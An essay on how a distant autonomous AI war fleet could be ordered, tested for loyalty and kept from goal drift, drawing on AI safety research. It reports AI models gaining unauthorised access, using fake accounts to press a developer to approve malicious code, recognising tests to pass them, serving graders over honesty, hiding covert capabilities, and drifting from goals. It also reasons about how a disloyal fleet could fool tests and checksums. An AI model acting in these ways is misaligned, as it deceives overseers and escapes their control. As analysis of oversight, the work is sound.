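The economics of contracts offers an argument for orders that state a purpose. When a contract can't cover every case, the party whose decisions most affect the result should decide the cases left out. At the colony, that is plainly the fleet. In the extreme case, an owner sells the firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of running it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the equivalent for an AI is to give it the true human utility function, meaning everything people value and not only the task in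 hand. A fleet that shared all those values could work from a one-line order, but if it shared only most of them, it could act on the difference across a whole star system.

Home would probably do best to give the fleet a broad purpose to pursue and narrow prohibitions on what it may never do. Prohibitions cannot conflict with one another, because the fleet can obey all of them at once by doing nothing. (An order such as "Never let a probe escape" doesn't qualify, because obeying it can require the fleet to act.) But the rogue AI can learn the prohibitions and exploit them. If the fleet may not fire on anything that houses innocent minds, the rogue AI has a reason to house some in every factory.

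Even a good mixture needs a clause for cases it does not cover, telling the fleet to stop, to ask home or to use its own judgement. Stopping gives the enemy time and asking takes 20 years, so a government that wanted to win would be tempted to let the fleet decide.

### Captains beyond reach

The British Admiralty relied on James Cook's judgement when it ordered him to sail on from Tahiti in search of a southern continent. Its secret instructions of 30 July 1768 were precise where it had some information to base them on. He was to sail south to latitude 40° and, if he found nothing, turn west until he met either the continent or New Zealand. In an emergency that nobody had foreseen, he was to take his officers' advice and do whatever he judged best for the service.

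The instructions also let Cook claim suitable places on the continent for the king, if the inhabitants consented. He never found the continent. In August 1770 he claimed the east coast of Australia instead, without the consent of the people who lived there. Whether he broke his orders depends on whether the consent clause applied to a coast it did not mention. The Admiralty promoted him when he returned. Home's safeguards could fail to apply in the same way if Home wrote them for the colony it expected and the fleet found something slightly different.

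British admirals fought under standing Fighting Instructions, whose rules included keeping their ships in line. At Toulon in 1744, Admiral Thomas Mathews left the line to attack the enemy, while Richard Lestock, who commanded the rear, obeyed the signal to form the line and stayed out of most of the fighting. Courts martial dismissed Mathews from the navy and acquitted Lestock. Twelve years later, off Minorca, Admiral John Byng refused to bear down on the French until his line was in order, citing Mathews's fate. Minorca fell, and a court martial convicted Byng of failing to do his utmost. A firing squad shot him in March 1757.

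The courts had taught Byng to put the rule before its purpose, and then punished him for doing so. Still, they influenced him from a great distance. He was thinking about a trial in England during a battle in the Mediterranean, when he had no way to consult London.

### Letters of last resort

Britain's missile submarines carry written orders for a situation in which no court might be left. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine armed with Trident nuclear missiles, and the navy locks them in safes on board. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government and killed both the prime minister and a designated deputy. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. By most accounts, the prime minister can order the commander to retaliate,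 hold fire, use personal judgement or join an ally's forces. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

A letter of last resort is far easier to write than a fleet's orders. It covers one decision for a crew whose patrol lasts months, and the next prime minister replaces it. No commander has had to act on one, so nobody knows how well the arrangement works.

### What held captains to their orders

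A naval captain had usually gone to sea young and spent years under other captains before getting a ship, so the Admiralty could leave a great deal out of its orders. Long training is the easiest part of this for home to imitate, because it can train its AIs for as long as it likes and put the same result in every ship. But identical AIs would probably all misread an order in the same way, whereas captains' misreadings tended to differ. Captains' training also only had to build on a human upbringing, which the AIs would lack.

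Career incentives would be harder to reproduce. Captains wanted promotion, prize money and a respected place in the society they came from. Home could promise its fleet a reward, but a fleet that has conquered a star system already holds more than home is likely to offer.

The courts depended on captains coming home and on witnesses. Officers in a line of battle could see one another's ships, and they testified about what their colleagues had done. The ships of an AI fleet could also watch each other and keep records. But the fleet would not have to return, and home could enforce a verdict only by sending another fleet. Home would keep what economists call formal authority, the right to decide, but lose real authority, the ability to enforce the decision.

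So the submarine is the closer parallel. With the government destroyed, a commander would have nobody to fear and no promotion to hope for, and would follow the letter only out of loyalty and habit. The commander still could not launch alone, because a launch takes several people acting together. Home could copy that safeguard by splitting control of the fleet's weapons among AIs with different training.

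### Human judgement in US policy

No current law was written for interstellar fleets, but US policy on autonomous weapons gives some idea of how much human control officials now consider enough. The main document, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that their design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that senior officials approve most of them twice, before formal development and again before fielding.

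The phrase about human judgement has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of human judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates. The standard doesn't require constant control, so a government could argue that people exercised their judgement when they chose the target, wrote the orders and launched the fleet.

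The directive's more detailed requirements are harder to meet from 10 light-years away.

| Requirement in the 2023 directive | A fleet 10 light-years away |
|---|---|
| Finish an engagement within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator | It can stop, but an answer takes 20 years |
| Allow people to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour | The command arrives 20 years after the behaviour |
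| Allow reprogramming fast enough for timely correction | The same delay applies |
| Get new approval if the algorithms, mission, setting, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially | The fleet could change all five before home heard of it |

Judgement before launch might be enough for a kill vehicle aimed at one planet. The directive classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the target, and it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior reviews. Judgement before launch is less clearly enough for a weapon that searches for anything matching a description. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation sighted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the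 strike would be responsible for the result. The same questions would apply to the fleet, whose sighting would be at least 20 years old.

Human judgement before an invasion ship's launch could satisfy the general phrase, but few of the requirements that make it specific. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not remove the duty to design for human judgement.

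On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, which may change how it words these duties. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, worried that a hasty revision might weaken commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". People at home could do this for a distant fleet only after a delay of years.

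The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee went further in its draft of the annual defence bill, which would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how the system selects targets. A distant fleet could keep the records, but human judgement exercised before launch would not meet the other three requirements. The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, so no AI could have the discretion that a letter of last resort can give a submarine commander. On 22 October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill.

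The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. If commanders at home revised a fleet's orders every year, a fleet travelling at half the speed of light to a colony 10 light-years away would receive ten revisions before it arrived, but only one if it travelled at nine-tenths the speed of light.

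## Testing the fleet's loyalty before it leaves

Revised orders are useful only if the fleet means to follow them, and home has to find out before launch whether it does. A loyal fleet would do what home intends even when nobody at home could see it or stop it. A disloyal fleet may be hostile, or it may only have learned to please its testers, in which case nobody knows what it will do once it is light-years away from them.

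### What home cannot stage

A company that releases an AI system on Earth keeps learning about it after release, and sometimes finds that its first check missed something. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a batch of records, which staff found in August while gathering material for an outside reviewer. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

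Home would get no second chance to find a flaw that its testers missed, because the flaw would leave with the fleet. The risk also grows with the number of launches. If home sent 50 fleets of separate designs, each with a 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance of launching at least one disloyal fleet would be about 40%.

The conditions that matter most are hard to reproduce in a test. Home wants to know how the fleet behaves when unobserved, but can't test this without observing it. Home also can't see what the fleet would do with the industry of a whole star system without giving it that industry. The fleet must also resist a hostile AI, perhaps a more intelligent one, that has had decades to prepare its lies and offers. A test of this would prove little unless the stand-in for that AI was convincing, and building a convincing one would create a new rogue AI on home's own territory.

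The decades the fleet will spend alone are easier to imitate, because fast hardware can run its software through simulated decades in much less time. But a simulation contains only what its designers put in, and a fleet clever enough to beat the colony might notice what is missing.

Conversely, a fleet that had fought thousands of simulated wars might mistake the real one for another simulation. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Even a loyal fleet might be careless with lives it believed were simulated.

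### What a passed test is worth

Passing a loyalty test is weak evidence that a fleet is loyal, because a disloyal fleet that wants to leave and knows it is being tested will also pass.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little:

P(disloyal, given a pass) = P(pass, given disloyal) × P(disloyal) / P(pass)

Suppose that a fleet has a 10% chance of being disloyal, that loyal fleets always pass the test, and that disloyal ones pass 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 such fleets, all 900 loyal ones and 90 of the 100 disloyal ones would pass. Disloyal fleets would then make up 90 of the 990 that passed, or 9.1%, so passing the test lowers the chance that a fleet is disloyal by less than one percentage point.

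| Chance that a disloyal fleet passes | Chance that a fleet which passed is disloyal |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

Running more tests helps only if a disloyal fleet has a separate chance of failing each one. If that chance is 10% per test, ten passes in a row reduce the risk of disloyalty to 3.7%. But a 90% pass rate might instead mean that nine out of ten disloyal designs can recognise any test that home can build. The first test would then catch the other tenth, and the risk would stay at 9.1% however many more tests the fleet passed.

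Home could also undo the benefit of testing by retraining fleets that fail. If retraining makes the ten disloyal fleets that failed better at passing without making them loyal, all 1,000 fleets pass and the risk is back to 10%. Something like this may already be happening. Companies report their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to game the benchmarks.

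The figures of 10% and 90% are only illustrative, because nobody can measure either one for a fleet that does not exist. However, experiments on current models give some reason to take a high pass rate seriously.

### Models that recognise tests

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that this was not good news because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Researchers then found the pattern in the model's internal activity that went with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, which raised the rate to about 8%.

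The true rate could be higher or lower than 8%, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of the test, and interfering with a model's internal activity may change its behaviour in other ways. Still, the perfect score was a poor guide to what the model would do once it was less sure it was being tested.

A dispute from October 2026 shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's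 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated.

Home would face the same disagreement with far more at stake. If one fleet design misbehaved in trials and its successor did not, engineers could reasonably see that as progress, but the successor might just be better at recognizing trials.

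### Whom a model tries to please

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI, an automated grader scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

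Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model serves its developers or its grader. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a company leadership that prefers honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. They then gave both copies the same work and compared their behavior. A model that serves its developers should follow the leadership's preference in both cases, and one that serves the grader should follow the grader's.

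They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model could complete the work only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
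| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest 91% of the time when it believed that honesty was to its advantage, so anyone who tested it only under that belief would have thought it fairly trustworthy. Further training had made the problem worse, widening the gap in honesty rates between the two beliefs from 16 percentage points to 78.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model to please the grader, the users or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method picked out the right one each time. But the evidence comes mostly from programming tasks, the effect varied from task to task, and nobody uses o3 without safety training as a product. The evidence shows that this kind of training can produce a model that behaves well for the wrong reason, but not how often the full training process does.

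A fleet that behaves well in tests for the wrong reason is a risk because its graders stay behind. Højmark and colleagues argue that if a model behaves well to please graders, nothing ties its behaviour to its developers' intentions once no grader is present. A model that pleased graders only to protect some other aim would have no reason to continue once they could no longer affect the outcome. An AI on Earth is seldom that far from supervision, but the fleet would be for most of its existence.

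The method may be more useful to home than the result, because it avoids part of the staging problem. Home doesn't need to build a fake star system if it can change what a copy of the fleet's AI believes. It could train one copy to believe that home still exists and another to believe that home died out long ago, then give both the same decision. If the two copies treated home's wishes differently, that would suggest the AI's loyalty depends on whether it believes home still exists, which an ordinary trial wouldn't reveal.

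It is uncertain whether this would work on a much stronger mind. Højmark and colleagues found no clear sign that their models doubted the planted beliefs, but on some tasks the models often failed to bring them to mind. A commander whose job is to see through a hostile AI's propaganda should be good at noticing beliefs that don't fit the rest of what it knows.

### Too weak to do harm

Developers can argue that an AI system is safe either because it would not do serious harm or because it could not. Today's safety cases depend heavily on the second argument.

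Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its section on misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught. Much of the later argument depends on this claim. Finding little misbehaviour is good evidence that there is little to find if a model is bad at hiding it, but almost no evidence if the model is good at hiding it. Among the limitations of its case, Anthropic lists the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that they recognise tests more often.

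Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and did not independently test the models.

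Limited capability was already part of the case a year earlier, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered older models. This argument stops holding as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

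Home could not rely on the fleet being too weak to fool its testers, because a fleet that weak would probably lose to the rogue AI. To win, the fleet must hide its forces, build an industry in secret and conceal its plans from an enemy that is trying to discover them, so training it for the war means training it to deceive.

Testers at home have advantages over the rogue AI. They have the fleet's software and training records, can run as many copies as they like, and can switch each one off. Home could also send only kill vehicles, which leave far less room for hidden aims, but they might not be enough to remove the colony.

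### Reading the fleet's mind

If home cannot tell a loyal fleet from a disloyal one by its behaviour, it could examine how the fleet's AI reaches its decisions. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained AI. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, researchers used it to learn from the model's internal activity what its answers had not shown.

A simpler way to follow a model's thinking is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity are therefore becoming more important.

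Those tools can already detect things a model does not write. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that found signs of Claude Opus 4.8 thinking about its grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic once aimed to explain neural networks completely. This has proved difficult, and the team now prioritises safety work that could prove useful within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into readable text is going better. Anthropic runs some monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

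Even if home's tools could explain 95% of what the fleet's AI does, they could easily miss a plan by the AI to keep the colony for itself. Such a plan might take up very little of the AI's thinking before launch, when there would be nothing to do about it yet, and so fall in the unexplained 5%. The AI might also have no plan yet, since a fleet that has never held a star system may have no view about giving one up. No tool can detect an intention that hasn't formed. Home would have to predict the intention from the fleet's more general dispositions, and that would take a deeper theory of how such minds work.

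### Proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof covers every case the specification allows for. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code. AI is reducing the work required, and according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, language models are making formal verification feasible at a much larger scale.

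Home could use proofs to check any part of the fleet whose job it can state exactly. For example, it could prove that the weapons software never fires unless two separate controllers agree, or that the fleet's receivers reject any message without a valid signature from home.

Loyalty cannot be stated that way. To prove that the fleet never attacks an innocent mind, home would need to define an innocent mind in terms of what the fleet's sensors record, and that definition would have the same gaps as a written order. If the definition is wrong, a valid proof won't stop the fleet from attacking the wrong targets. Having the AI's full software doesn't help much either, because a neural network's program is short and its behavior depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody wrote to a specification.

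A proof also depends on its assumptions about the machine. The seL4 proof held only if the processor worked as its designers described. In 2018, researchers showed that many common processors leaked secrets through differences in timing, which the proof did not cover. A fleet would make new hardware from local material, so any proof made before launch would rest on assumptions about machines that don't exist yet.

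Verified parts would still be useful because home would have to rely on the AI's goals for less, though it would still rely on them for the choice of what to attack. Forethought's essay on AI enforcers makes provable security a condition for sending them, but an AI that is secure against tampering could still be disloyal.

### A long trial close to home

Home could also have the fleet operate for decades in the outer solar system before sending it to the colony. At 1,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, a message takes nearly six days each way, so the fleet would have to run its own affairs from hour to hour. Home could have it mine comets, build factories, copy its machines in small numbers and then dismantle everything on request.

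Such a trial would be good at exposing unintended failures, such as equipment that wears out, orders that turn out to be ambiguous, and goals that shift as the fleet gains experience. It would give home its first real evidence of how fast these changes occur, though it would not prevent later ones. It would also show whether the fleet gives up useful things when asked, at least while the stakes are small.

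A thirty-year trial in the outer solar system would be much weaker against a fleet that was biding its time. The fleet would know that home's forces were days or months away and that its whole future depended on a good report. Under those conditions, a patient disloyal fleet would behave as well as a loyal one for all thirty years, since a machine that does not age loses little by waiting.

The trial also endangers home's population, because a fleet that rebels would do so nearby. That is still better than discovering the same fault 10 light-years away, since home could respond with its full strength. Meanwhile, the colony keeps growing. If its industry doubled every ten years, a 30-year trial would leave the fleet facing an enemy eight times as strong, and home would feel pressure to cut the trial short.

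### Better tools than ours

Optimists can reply that all this evidence comes from the 2020s, when AI companies were still inventing their methods. A civilisation that can send fleets to other stars would have had far longer to work on the problem, and far better AI to help. It might read an AI's goals as easily as engineers now read a circuit diagram. Today's models also give some reason for hope. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", but is very worried about later ones.

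This is a good reason not to assume that today's failures will continue, but better rockets don't guarantee better loyalty tests. Cotra describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent, with no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, while capabilities have advanced very fast. Home's testing tools would need to be ahead of the AIs they test, which would also be improving. If home used AI to do the testing, it would first have to know that the AI testers were loyal.

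By the rough estimate in the Bayes example, the tools would have to catch more than 99 out of every 100 disloyal fleets to bring a 10% risk of disloyalty down to one in a thousand. Home could measure the catch rate by building disloyal AIs on purpose, as Højmark and colleagues built models with known loyalties, and counting how many its tools caught. Home would need about 300 catches without a miss to be 95% confident that the rate was at least 99%, and that result would apply only to the kinds of disloyalty it knew how to plant. The test AIs would also have to be as capable as the fleet's commander, because catching weaker ones would not show that the tools work on stronger ones. Home would therefore have to build and contain about 300 disloyal AIs, each able to conquer a star system.

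## Keeping the fleet's goals unchanged in flight and through copying

A fleet's goals could change in four ways after it leaves home. Damage or copying errors could corrupt them, or experience could change how the fleet applies them. The fleet could also design successors that don't share them, and its ships could pick up bad behaviour from one another. Engineers already know how to deal with random corruption. The other three changes come from the fleet's intelligence, which is the reason for sending it.

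### Damage and copying errors

Radiation flips bits in a ship's memory during the voyage, and at the colony the fleet's machines copy themselves over and over. If each new copy has a chance e of carrying an error that changes its goals, the chance of at least one altered copy among n is

P = 1 − (1 − e)^n

When e is one in a billion and n is one million, P is about 0.1%. But machines that double in number every year grow from a million to a billion in ten years, and by then P is 63%.

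One altered machine among so many would do little harm unless it multiplied faster than the rest. Suppose one machine in a population of a million loses the limit on its own growth, and its line doubles twice a year while the others double once. After 20 years, its descendants would make up about half the population.

In 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no cautious civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because a mutation might lead the probes to destroy their makers' home world or turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes (recounted in Wiley, 2011, *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*). They were answering the physicist Frank Tipler, who had conceded the danger but thought that engineers could design probes so that any mutated copy would fail to work. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough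 to ensure this.

A checksum is a short number calculated from a file. Before switching on a new machine, the parent recalculates the checksum from the copy and scraps the copy if the result is wrong. With a 256-bit checksum, a random error has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of going undetected. That reduces an e of one in a billion to about 10^-86, and no star system holds enough matter to build enough copies to make P significant.

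Checksums detect errors but don't repair them. To repair them, engineers use error-correcting codes, the simplest of which stores several copies of every bit and takes a majority vote. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between repairs, and the commander's software fills ten trillion bits. With three copies of each bit, about 30 bits would still be wrong after every repair. With five copies, the chance of even one wrong bit would be about one in 10,000, and with seven, about one in three billion. Practical codes do as well with much less storage.

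Wiley also compares probes with the human body, which goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime. That is roughly 100,000 times the number of copies needed to put a probe at every star in the galaxy, yet many people never get cancer. The comparison is loose, because nobody knows whether a probe would copy itself as reliably as a cell does, although a digital file is much easier to check than a cell. A runaway line of replicators could also threaten everybody, whereas a tumour kills one person.

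The biologist Axel Kowald raised a different objection in 2015, more about the machinery than the software. A slightly inaccurate machine makes slightly worse parts, machines with those parts make even worse ones, and eventually the line of machines breaks down in what Kowald calls an error catastrophe. Higher accuracy takes more resources, and Kowald argued that even the best compromise between accuracy and resource use would end this way.

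The usual reply is that copying can be almost perfect. Errors build up only if each machine passes on its own inaccuracies. If it checks every new part against a digital blueprint and rejects the bad ones, each generation is built to the same standard. It can also recalibrate its instruments against something that never wears out, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom. An error catastrophe would also be fairly safe for those at home, since the fleet would stop working. The mutation that Sagan and Newman feared would have to remove a machine's restraint and leave everything else working, which random damage seldom does.

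The literature on probes is less reassuring about what happens if a dangerous mutant appears. Wiley argues that mutants could not wipe out the other probes by preying on them, because probes racing outwards at top speed are hard to catch. But a war fleet's machines would spend decades together in one star system, where a mutant could easily reach them. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, expects sensible civilisations to replicate their machines slowly and keep them open to audit, but a fleet that grew slowly while facing an industrialised enemy would probably lose.

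Perfect copying also passes any flaw in the original to every ship. Imagine 1,000 ships and a 1% chance that a given design has a fatal flaw. If every ship has its own design, at least one is almost certain to be flawed, but there would be about 990 sound ships to contain the ten or so flawed ones. If all the ships are identical, there is a 99% chance that none is flawed and a 1% chance that all are. Home should prefer identical ships if even one flawed ship could ruin everything, and varied ships if the sound ones could stop the flawed ones.

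Checksums also don't protect against deliberate changes. A ship that altered its own goals could calculate a new checksum to match. Home could sign the goal file with a secret key that the fleet doesn't have, but the fleet builds its own hardware at the colony and could build computers that don't check the signature.

### Learning from experience

Experience could gradually change how the fleet interprets words such as "hostile", even if the file containing its orders stays intact.

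Suppose that half of the colony's mining machines carry weapons. After losing several ships to armed miners, the fleet fires on the next hundred it meets. It can't tell from the wreckage which ones were armed, so it records them all as hostile. An AI that learns from those records, which include no harmless miners, will conclude that miners are nearly always hostile. The fleet will then fight a much broader war, and a checksum won't reveal the problem because the text of its order hasn't changed.

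Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured how well four language models kept to a written goal. Each model managed a simulated share portfolio and was told either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. It then received news articles and emails that promoted the opposite goal but never ordered it to change. On a scale from 0 for no drift to 1 for complete drift, models told simply to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them to pursue only profit and ignore emissions greatly reduced the drift.

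The models had more trouble when they had to switch goals temporarily. Arike and colleagues told them to pursue profit for a while, as a means of cutting emissions later, and then to return to their real goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal even after 64 rounds, when its record was more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments) long, about the length of a novel. Models that drifted were worse at selling the shares they no longer needed than at choosing new ones.

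The fleet would face a similar switch. It would spend decades building factories and weapons as a means to an end, and it might come to value them for their own sake. If it behaved like the trading models, it would be more likely to keep what it already had than to acquire more.

Arike and colleagues tentatively concluded that the drifting models were continuing the pattern of their own past behaviour. The length of the record did not seem to be the main cause, since most models drifted much less when the researchers replaced the early rounds with filler of the same length. When the researchers filled the record with meaningless replies, the models increasingly produced meaningless replies too.

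Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that every model they tried except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 rounds. They then gave the newer models the full record of GPT-4o mini's drift and had them take over from it, and several continued to drift. Some recognized the goal but did not fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all the trading tests.

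This weakens an obvious safeguard, which is to carry a sealed copy of the original commander and restart from it every few years. The restarted commander would have its original goals, but it would need to read the records of the war to do its job, and reading them could make its goals drift in the same way.

Drift can also favour some values over others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row, with a standing instruction to put one value above another, and planted comments in the code that argued for the opposite. GPT-5 mini at first obeyed an instruction to put efficiency above security, but by the ninth task it was breaking that instruction in every run. Comments arguing against an instruction to put security first had no such effect. A fleet would likewise be most likely to abandon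 orders that conflict with its deeper values. That could save lives if the orders were bad and the values good, but it would also give the enemy a way to manipulate the fleet.

Home could try to prevent all this by freezing the commander's mind at launch. This would do little harm during the voyage, since there is almost nothing to learn between the stars and the commander could spend most of the flight switched off. At the colony it would be a severe handicap. The rogue AI would study the fleet's tactics and adapt, while the fleet, unable to adapt in return, would remain vulnerable to tactics that had already worked against it.

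Home would ideally let the fleet learn tactics while keeping its values fixed, but current systems don't separate the two well. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) let AI assistants revise their own instructions, memory or tools as they worked. On 720 later tests, these revisions raised the share of tasks completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. But the revised assistants broke safety rules in 43.9% of the tests, while otherwise identical assistants that had made no revisions never did. For example, one revised assistant had built a tool that hid private details only when asked to.

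That contrast overstates the danger, because Das and colleagues searched for tests that would produce it. Across all the versions they tried during the search, the failure rates were 32% with revisions and 24% without. A monitor that read one model's reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful responses. It did worse when the fault lay inside a tool, because the assistant's reasoning could look harmless while the tool did the damage. Accumulated memory alone can also make a model less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding model refused harmful instructions 45% less often once it could draw on strategies from its earlier work.

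Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that drift is unavoidable in a group of AIs that keeps improving itself in complete isolation, which is roughly the fleet's situation. Their proof starts from a standard result in information theory:

I(S; t + 1) ≤ I(S; t)

Here I(S; t) is the amount of information the group contains at step t about S, its makers' standard of safe behaviour. Once the group is cut off from its makers, that amount can't increase. Wang and colleagues put small models through 20 rounds of self-training, and the harmfulness of the models' responses to harmful requests rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale.

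But the inequality only rules out an increase in the information. A fleet that carried an intact copy of its original commander would still have all of it. To show a decline, Wang and colleagues must also assume that safe behaviour fades when it stops appearing in the training data. Their suggested remedies include comparing the group with its original model at intervals and returning to the last safe version if it has drifted too far.

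For a fleet, the comparison would be the hard part. After 20 years of war, the original commander would know nothing of the enemy's methods, so it might not be able to tell a sensible new tactic from a corrupt one. Restoring the earlier version would also throw away what the fleet had learned, perhaps in the middle of a battle.

### Building a smarter successor

The rogue AI may have made itself more intelligent while the fleet was in flight. If so, the commander may decide that it can win only by designing a smarter successor. A checksum can't show whether the successor has the same goals as the commander, because the successor is supposed to be different.

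*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems faced by agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats designing a successor as a special kind of principal-agent problem. The initial agent decides exactly what its successor will be like, but the successor is much more intelligent. A fleet that built such a successor would be in the same position towards it as home was towards the fleet.

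In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied what they called tiling agents, which build successors that share their essential properties. According to the research proposal *Seeking Collaborators*, a set of properties tiles if an agent and a successor that both have those properties will never change them when they modify themselves.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an obstacle in logic. Suppose that the commander acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action serves its goal, and that it wants a successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee everything a smarter successor will do. To approve the successor in advance, it would have to prove that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states:

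If T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T proves X.

Now let X be a falsehood, such as 0 = 1. If the commander could prove in T that T's proofs are always right, it could also prove that 0 = 1, and T would be worthless. A commander with a consistent T therefore can't prove that a successor using T is trustworthy. It could vouch for a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent can't affirm the soundness of even its own present reasoning.

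Logicians have found partial solutions to this problem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed infinite chains of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and all retain at least a set level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) replaces the standard logics of knowledge and belief with versions that avoid the obstacle.

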